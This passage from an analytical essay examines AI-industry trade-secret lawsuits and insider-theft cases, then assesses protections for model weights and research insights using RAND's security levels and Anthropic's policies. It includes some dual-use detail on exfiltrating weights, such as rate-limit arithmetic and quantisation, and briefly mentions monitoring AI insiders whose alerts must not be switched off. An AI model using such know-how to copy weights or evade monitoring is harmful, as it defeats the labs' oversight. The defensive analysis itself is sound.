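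The amended complaint claimed that OpenAI had persuaded Li, while he was a job candidate, to give up xAI's secrets. Lin rejected this claim on 15 June. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) summarizes her reasoning that asking a new hire about past work is different from encouraging theft. xAI had also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). Lin called further attempts "futile" and did not let xAI amend again. She was ruling on OpenAI's liability, so the dismissal does not clear Li.

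Sarah Tishler, a litigator at Beck Reed Riden, summed up the February order by saying that "hiring from a competitor is not the same as stealing trade secrets from one". She added that xAI had to show that OpenAI "actually received and used" the secrets. That is a little too strict, since knowingly acquiring a stolen secret is enough, but xAI had not plausibly alleged that either.

Waymo had much more on Uber:

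| | Waymo against Uber | xAI against OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did the employee take files? | Google's logs showed it, and Uber did not deny it | xAI alleged it and cited Li's written admission |
| Did the new employer know? | Levandowski told Uber about five discs before the purchase, and Uber commissioned the Stroz report | xAI alleged no facts from which Lin could infer it |
| Did the secrets reach a product? | Two features of Uber's lidar matched Waymo's | xAI alleged no use that Lin found plausible |
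| How did the suit end? | Settlement on the fifth day of trial | Dismissal before trial |

Waymo did not have all of this when it sued, but the drawing that the supplier emailed it by mistake and Otto's Nevada filing at least pointed to Uber's own hardware. xAI had no similar evidence about OpenAI's model. A company in xAI's position may need its rival's internal records to describe what the rival did wrong, but it will lose the suit if it can't describe this plausibly.

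### Apple against OpenAI

On 10 July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products, and two former Apple employees, Tang Yew Tan and Chang Liu. Tan oversaw the design of the iPhone at Apple and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, and Liu is an engineer. Apple and OpenAI were still partners at the time, with ChatGPT built into Apple's products. JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026) quotes the complaint's claim of a "coordinated pattern of misconduct at an institutional level".

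The alleged secrets concern consumer devices, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the dispute does not centre on AI models. The case is therefore better evidence about insiders moving to an AI company than about theft from one. Apple alleges that Tan and Liu used its confidential information to help OpenAI develop hardware and to learn more from Apple employees in job interviews. It also alleges that they coached new hires to avoid scrutiny when leaving Apple. In August Apple said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

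OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it has "no interest in other companies' trade secrets". It asked the court to dismiss Apple's suit, and Judge Edward Davila was due to hear that motion on 1 October. Cult of Mac reports that Apple objected to OpenAI's use of text messages and an interview guide at this stage, and argued that it should not have to spell out its secrets in a public filing.

Davila's order of 13 October dealt with evidence and left the merits undecided. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) describes what he gave Apple:

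- forensic copies of devices that the defendants had already collected;
- the guides and scripts OpenAI used to interview Apple employees for its hardware group;
- Liu's chat messages since January with Alyssa Peng, who is not a defendant;
- depositions of Liu, Tan, Peng and a representative of the corporate defendants.

Davila refused, for now, to order early disclosure of all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries. Those records would probably be the best evidence of whether Apple's secrets affected OpenAI's designs, but he thought Apple should seek them through ordinary discovery. He also put off requests for "Apple Originated Information", a term he found "amorphous". Waymo had similarly annoyed Alsup by claiming too much.

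Apple's forensic expert concluded that Liu used a file containing a trade secret in March 2026, and that in June he told Peng to have Apple-issued devices "restored". The defendants' expert found no evidence that Liu had used such a file with any AI platform. Both could be right, since a file can be used without being given to an AI platform. The defendants also said that Apple does not claim that Liu or Peng deleted anything. Davila declined to choose between the experts, but he found Apple's fear of losing logs and metadata "well-taken". The shredded discs and missing texts in Waymo's case show why it matters to copy evidence early.

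The next day OpenAI made a similar accusation, alleging that an employee had sent more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts before returning to Apple. Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reports that OpenAI asked for time to investigate and possibly file counterclaims. Apple said it could not find any confidential OpenAI information.

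Apple's case against OpenAI looks stronger than xAI's was, mainly because one of the alleged participants is a senior OpenAI executive, which makes it harder for OpenAI to blame rogue recruits. But *Apple v. OpenAI*, by the law firm MBHB, notes that OpenAI can cite the xAI ruling on interview questions in its defence.

### The recording device at OpenAI

The newest case involves an audio recorder rather than copied files. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found the recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was wrapped in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI determined that it had been there for about two days. On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025.

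Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the evidence prosecutors allege. Cameras showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it. On 5 October he allegedly went in and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened an unattended bag in another room and found his wallet and a second, similar recorder. Prosecutors also say he had used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars.

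Alfozan faces one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). Prosecutors said he had booked one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia on 12 October for himself, his wife and their baby son, and that the Saudi government had originally paid for the wife's and son's tickets. The defence says his wife left later because of visa problems.

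No one has charged Alfozan with trade secret theft or with working for Saudi Arabia. On 24 November, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond. The defence said in its motion that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" for either theory, as Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume their investigation was complete. The next stage of the case is set for January 2027, according to 凤凰网.

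TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. But if the allegation is true, Alfozan was after conversations in the meeting room rather than weights, and file access logs would not have shown the recording.

### Proving use inside a trained model

Waymo had trouble proving use even though Uber's lidar was a physical object, with measurements that an expert could compare with a stolen drawing.

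A trained model offers much less to compare. If a rival uses a better recipe for mixing training data that an engineer brought over, the recipe affects billions of weights, but the weights don't record which recipe produced them. A different recipe might produce a model that performs just as well. Even with the finished model, an expert would need the training code, experiment logs and internal messages, all held by the rival, to find out how it was built. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* observes that xAI would have faced this problem next if its suit had survived.

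How hard it is to trace stolen material depends on what was taken. Stolen weights would be fairly easy to recognise if the owner could inspect the rival's copy, because two separate training runs would not produce the same billions of numbers. Investigators can compare source code line by line. Algorithmic insights are much harder to trace, and the hardest are probably negative secrets, which are knowledge of what does not work. A lab that skips an experiment because a new hire knows it failed elsewhere may have no record of skipping it.

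Courts can infer use from circumstances instead. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a self-driving company accused its former chief executive and a former hardware director of taking secrets to a new rival, AllRide. Judge Davila, who is now hearing Apple's suit, granted WeRide a preliminary injunction. The former employees had access to WeRide's technology, and AllRide soon demonstrated similar driving abilities. As part of its case for use, WeRide contended that AllRide had not had enough time to develop those abilities independently. If all three points hold, use of the stolen material is the most likely explanation.

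The argument about speed is the weak one for AI labs because it requires a decent estimate of how long honest development would have taken, which depends on the rival's computing power, published research and what its new engineers lawfully know. AllRide was a young company with little earlier work to point to. OpenAI, however, had been training large language models for years before xAI existed, so a sudden improvement in its models would be little evidence that it had used xAI's secrets.

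The inference was never tested at trial in *WeRide* either. In 2020 Davila imposed terminating sanctions, which decide a case against a party as punishment, because the defence had destroyed evidence. Uber might have faced similar sanctions over its missing texts if Alsup had found that it destroyed them on purpose. A defendant who deletes evidence of use therefore risks losing the case, but the trade secret owner has to show that the evidence existed and that the defendant was responsible for its loss.

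### What Waymo v. Uber contributes as legal precedent

*Waymo v. Uber* does not appear to have influenced the rulings for OpenAI or against Ding. This is unsurprising because the case settled without a verdict or an appeal on whether Uber used the secrets, and one trial judge's orders do not bind another. Lawyers can still cite Alsup's orders as persuasive, especially on early injunctions and on privilege for a report like Stroz Friedberg's. However, Lin's dismissal of xAI's suit is more recent and involves more similar facts on the question that matters most to a lab accused of benefiting from a recruit's theft, and it favours the lab.

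## What the case implies for protecting model weights and research secrets

A lab that cannot show what a rival did with its secrets will probably lose in court, as xAI did, so it has good reason to stop the secrets from leaving. Levandowski's case seems to support this. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. A trusted senior employee could take core files with the access his job gave him.
2. The owner noticed only months later.
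3. The courts acted only after the loss.
4. So AI labs need to prevent insider theft, and not just sue over it afterwards.

The first three points are true of Google, but Google caused most of the delay itself. Waymo got its injunction 17 months after the download. Google took about ten of those months to look at its logs, while the court granted the injunction 11 weeks after Waymo sued. A company that checked its logs every week might have gone to court before Uber bought Otto. The case therefore supports fast detection at least as strongly as it supports prevention.

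### Who uses the case this way

Most people who draw this lesson from Levandowski seem to be thinking of companies in general. The business magazine Entrepreneur argued, while the allegations were still unproved, that the same thing could happen to any company, and that technology firms should monitor staff as strictly as financial firms do. In ClearanceJobs, Christopher Burgess, who advises organisations on insider risk, found it "difficult to fathom" that Google had missed Levandowski's new company. Both articles repeat the mistaken story that a misdirected document alerted Google. Troutman also drew lessons from the case in 2020.

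Writers on AI security tend to use Ding's case instead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the risk from former employees with a 2025 indictment of an engineer who uploaded a technology firm's secrets and left to start a company. They don't name him, but the description fits Ding, whom a grand jury indicted again that year, according to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used Ding's case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* to show how easily an insider could get past Google's security, which he thought was probably the best of any AI lab's. eSecurity Planet's *Former Google Engineer Convicted in AI Trade Secret Theft Case* also bases its advice to employers on Ding's case.

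Ding's case is the closer match to insider theft at an AI lab, since he took AI secrets and had a start-up in China. But Levandowski's case has a much fuller public record of what Uber knew when it bought his company and what a court could do about the theft.

### Model weights

Waymo's lidar files differ from both of the things an AI lab most wants to protect.

| | Waymo's lidar files | Model weights | Algorithmic insights |
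|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 9.7 GB | Terabytes for a frontier model | From a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Who needs a copy | Hardware engineers, who routinely copied the whole server | Very few people, since most staff can use a model without reading the file | Often a whole research team |
| What a thief still has to do | Design and build a lidar | Find enough computing power to run the model | Train a model |
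| Can it leave in someone's head? | Partly | No | Often |

Size helps the defender. RAND (2024), in its report *Securing AI Model Weights*, pointed out that files of several terabytes are easier to monitor and harder to copy unnoticed. Suppose a lab limits the data that can leave the servers holding its weights to 9.7 GB a day, which is what Levandowski took. He would still have got everything in one day. For a one-terabyte model, the same limit gives:

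1,000 GB ÷ 9.7 GB per day ≈ 103 days

A limit like this only slows a thief down. Google's ten-month delay would have been long enough to copy the model almost three times. A thief could also shrink the file by storing each weight with a quarter as many bits, which would cut the 103 days to 26 but make the model somewhat worse. The lab can't set the limit at zero, because the servers have to send answers to customers.

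A limit on network traffic also doesn't stop someone from copying weights off a laptop with a card reader. To prevent that, the lab has to keep the weights off laptops. RAND's framework, which has five security levels for increasingly capable attackers, expects this from the second level up. RAND also recommends interfaces that let staff work with a model without being able to copy the weights.

Some staff still need access to the weights, but a lab can require a second person to approve each request. Anthropic was planning controls of this kind in October 2024, according to the web page for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Nobody would have standing high-level access to the weights. To get temporary access with the fewest permissions possible, an employee would have to justify the request, confirm it with a hardware key and get a colleague's approval. Anthropic also planned to use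 fake weights as bait for intruders.

Requiring a colleague's approval might not have stopped Levandowski, since many of his colleagues knew about his start-up and some left with him. Someone from the security department would be a better approver, especially when the person asking is a senior manager.

Prevention matters more for weights than it did for lidar because a court can do less after a theft. Alsup's injunction had force because Uber had a large American business to lose if it disobeyed. Even so, the NEWCO drive never turned up. Uber also still had to build a working lidar, which gave Waymo some protection.

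Someone who steals weights can run the model almost immediately. RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4. Returning one copy doesn't remove the others. If the thief posts the weights online, no court order will get them back, and if a foreign intelligence service has them, an American court has nobody to enforce its order against.

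A court order would still be useful against an American rival, because the court's experts could inspect the data centres where the rival ran the model. Stolen weights also lose commercial value as better models come out, though this does little to reduce the danger if the model can help someone make a weapon.

No public case seems to involve a frontier lab's employee taking its weights. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, from Meta and the French company Mistral. Meta had given its weights to outside researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. The lack of a public insider case is weak evidence that weights are safe from insiders, since a lab might miss a theft or keep quiet about it.

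### Algorithmic insights

Levandowski's case is much less useful here. Waymo could prove the theft because he took files, but an engineer who remembers a technique doesn't have to download anything. Courthouse News' *Worker Mobility & Trade Secrets Still at Odds After Waymo-Uber War* similarly says that companies don't sue over negative secrets alone because they would struggle to detect the loss unless files had also gone missing.

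Valuable insights can also be very small. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind most large language models. It is simple enough to leak in an overheard phone call, so a limit of 9.7 GB a day would not protect it.

The same report explains why such secrets are worth stealing. In language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months as algorithms improved. Over a year that comes to:

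2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times less computing power

Stolen weights give a rival one model, while a better training method can improve every model the rival trains afterward. The rival still needs chips, data and engineers to use the method, so stealing it is most useful to a company or state that already has them.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner was fairly optimistic that labs could defend these secrets. He thought only dozens of people at a lab needed the key implementation details of any one breakthrough, and the lab could vet and monitor them. He also pointed to trading firms, which had kept their edge even though employees told him an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe it out. That is good evidence that secrecy is possible, but many trading firms can hold departing staff to non-compete agreements, and labs in California can't.

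### RAND's levels and what they would have caught

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's framework from model weights to research insights with input from 20 experts. Ten of them attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The experts rated how feasible different attacks were for five classes of attacker, which range from one person with a few days and $1,000 to a state operation with 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. Insiders fall in the third class, along with criminal hacking groups.

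The report lists 44 attack vectors, or ways to get at an insight. Of these, 38 come from the work on weights and six are new, including former employees, conversations designed to draw out secrets, and hidden recorders. (OpenAI staff found the recorder in their conference room about ten weeks after RAND published the list.) The experts worried most about attacks on people. They thought even the weakest attackers could exploit former employees, mainly because employers handle departures badly.

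Level 3 introduces a formal insider-threat programme, which includes screening new hires, spot checks and software that looks for unusual behaviour. Controls at that level could have detected or prevented most of what Levandowski did.

| What Levandowski did | A control that might have stopped or exposed it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Copied a server he did not normally use | Software that flags unusual behaviour | 3 |
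| Attached a card reader to his laptop | Ban on removable storage | 3 |
| Wiped the laptop | Central management of devices | 3 |
| Exported Google Drive documents to a personal device | Software that detects or blocks sensitive files on their way out | 3 |
| Resigned without notice | Structured exit procedures | 2 |
| Planned the move with colleagues at his house | Insider-risk surveillance, perhaps | 4 |

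Level 3 also includes clipboard controls, which might have caught Ding pasting source material into a notes app. Neither man used methods that would have required stronger controls to stop. The argument for levels 4 and 5 depends on what foreign intelligence services could do, and Levandowski's theft provides no evidence about that.

The higher levels are also far more expensive. At level 4, two people must be present or approve access to the most sensitive insights. Staff must report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel, and submit to searches when they leave secure rooms. They can work remotely only from approved places. Level 5 bans remote work on insights, requires government-style security clearance or an equivalent, and can include living quarters on site. Nobody may work across the most sensitive compartments, which makes work harder for AI researchers, who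 often need to combine ideas from several areas. Some of these measures would take years to set up or need government help.

The experts mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2. They also agreed that the measures at higher levels would be costly, but disagreed about whether the added security was worth it. Their ratings are informed guesses, not measurements of how often each control works. The group was strong on security but had only one specialist in AI research and one in AI safety, so the list of threats is more reliable than any estimate of how the controls would affect research.

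### What labs promise about insiders

Anthropic protects its most powerful models under safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). In May 2025 it narrowed the security part of ASL-3, according to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. After the change it excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning people who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights. The revised standard would not have covered theft by someone with Levandowski's kind of access to weights.

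Anthropic said the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards to make chemical or biological weapons. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, which gets round a model's safeguards, than through theft, and said few employees could steal the weights. Anthropic may be right that a jailbreak is more likely, but a thief who published the weights would also give everyone a model without safeguards, and the company can fix a jailbreak much more easily than it can recall a published file.

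Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the main text no longer lists which attackers are out of scope. The version in force since July 2026 neither repeats nor withdraws the exclusion. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, so the minimum it guarantees probably still excludes the same attackers.

Anthropic recommends a much stricter standard for AI systems that could dramatically speed up AI research. Developers of these systems should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the most access, including the chief executive, would get little help in causing a catastrophe. In November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for such systems, based on what it expected from future models. But it recommends the standard for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following it alone. The standard also concerns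 catastrophic harm, so a lab could meet it and still lose valuable trade secrets to a rival.

Google's logs recorded the theft, but nobody read them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) aims to bring records of all critical AI development into one place by 1 January 2027 and to have AI analyse them for concerning behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. This could help a lab detect a theft much sooner than Google did, provided that someone acts on the alerts and the people being monitored can't switch them off.

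Anthropic has also tested working in isolated environments. In May 2026 it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes to find out how much they would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It gave no figure for the reduction.

Google DeepMind has also published a framework with security levels. According to Situational Awareness, the company rated itself at level 0 in 2024, on a scale that goes up to 4, meaning it had only basic security measures.

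### Job changes, shared research and the cost of secrecy

At a hearing in November 2017, Alsup said the Waymo case was about "the right of employees to leave their employment and continue their profession" elsewhere. California protects that right strongly. It bans non-competes and rejects the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, under which a court can block a job move because the employee would inevitably use the old employer's secrets in the new job.

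California has protected negative secrets, meaning knowledge of what doesn't work, since 1984. Courthouse News reports that critics think this undermines workers' freedom to change jobs. Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, called having to forget what doesn't work "wasteful for the goal of innovation". Gonzalez, Uber's lawyer, gave the example of an engineer who knows from her last job that moving a surgical device to the left will hit a nerve. If the warning is a trade secret, she would have to keep quiet while her new employer makes the same mistake. Gonzalez said some engineers avoid joining rivals because they fear a lawsuit.

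US Attorney Anderson answered the general objection when he announced the charges against Levandowski. "All of us have the right to change jobs," he said, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, but not to "fill our pockets on the way out the door". Waymo's lawyer, Amy Candido, said the draft jury instructions already excluded know-how well known in the industry from trade secret protection.

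These replies work well for files, because a ban on removable storage doesn't stop anyone from changing jobs. They work less well for an unpublished training method that a researcher helped to invent. The method is not well known in the industry, and the researcher can remember it without copying a file. A lab in California can't keep that researcher from joining a rival, so its main remaining option is to limit how many people learn the method.

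Limiting what people know can hinder research, because researchers learn from each other. Laura Pedraza-Farina, a law professor at Northwestern University, argued in a 2017 study that innovative ideas usually start in informal networks that cross company lines, and that Silicon Valley's early success depended on such sharing. The trade secret expert James Pooley countered that more than 90 per cent of research spending goes on learning what doesn't work, and that companies would spend less if a departing employee could give the results to a competitor. He also told critics to "just look around" at how well California had done since 1984. That argument is weak, because California banned non-competes throughout the same period, and its success could equally be due to people moving freely.

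Aschenbrenner acknowledged that a security measure that slows research by 10 per cent might hurt one lab in competition with the others. But if every American lab accepted it, he argued, the country would be better off keeping a lead at 90 per cent speed than working at full speed and having everything stolen. This is a good argument for common rules, since no lab wants to slow down alone. However, it assumes that foreign states will steal everything without the measures and very little with them. If the measures stop only half the thefts, or if sharing matters as much as Pedraza-Farina thinks, the country could be better off without them.

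Secrecy inside a lab can also weaken the checks on the lab itself. Anthropic's policy once required it to share its unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Since July 2026, the policy has required it to share them with at least 200 employees, while the rest see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it made the change because the company had grown and needed to compartmentalise very sensitive information. The change reduces the number of people who can leak the most sensitive details, but also the number who can tell whether the company has described its risks honestly.
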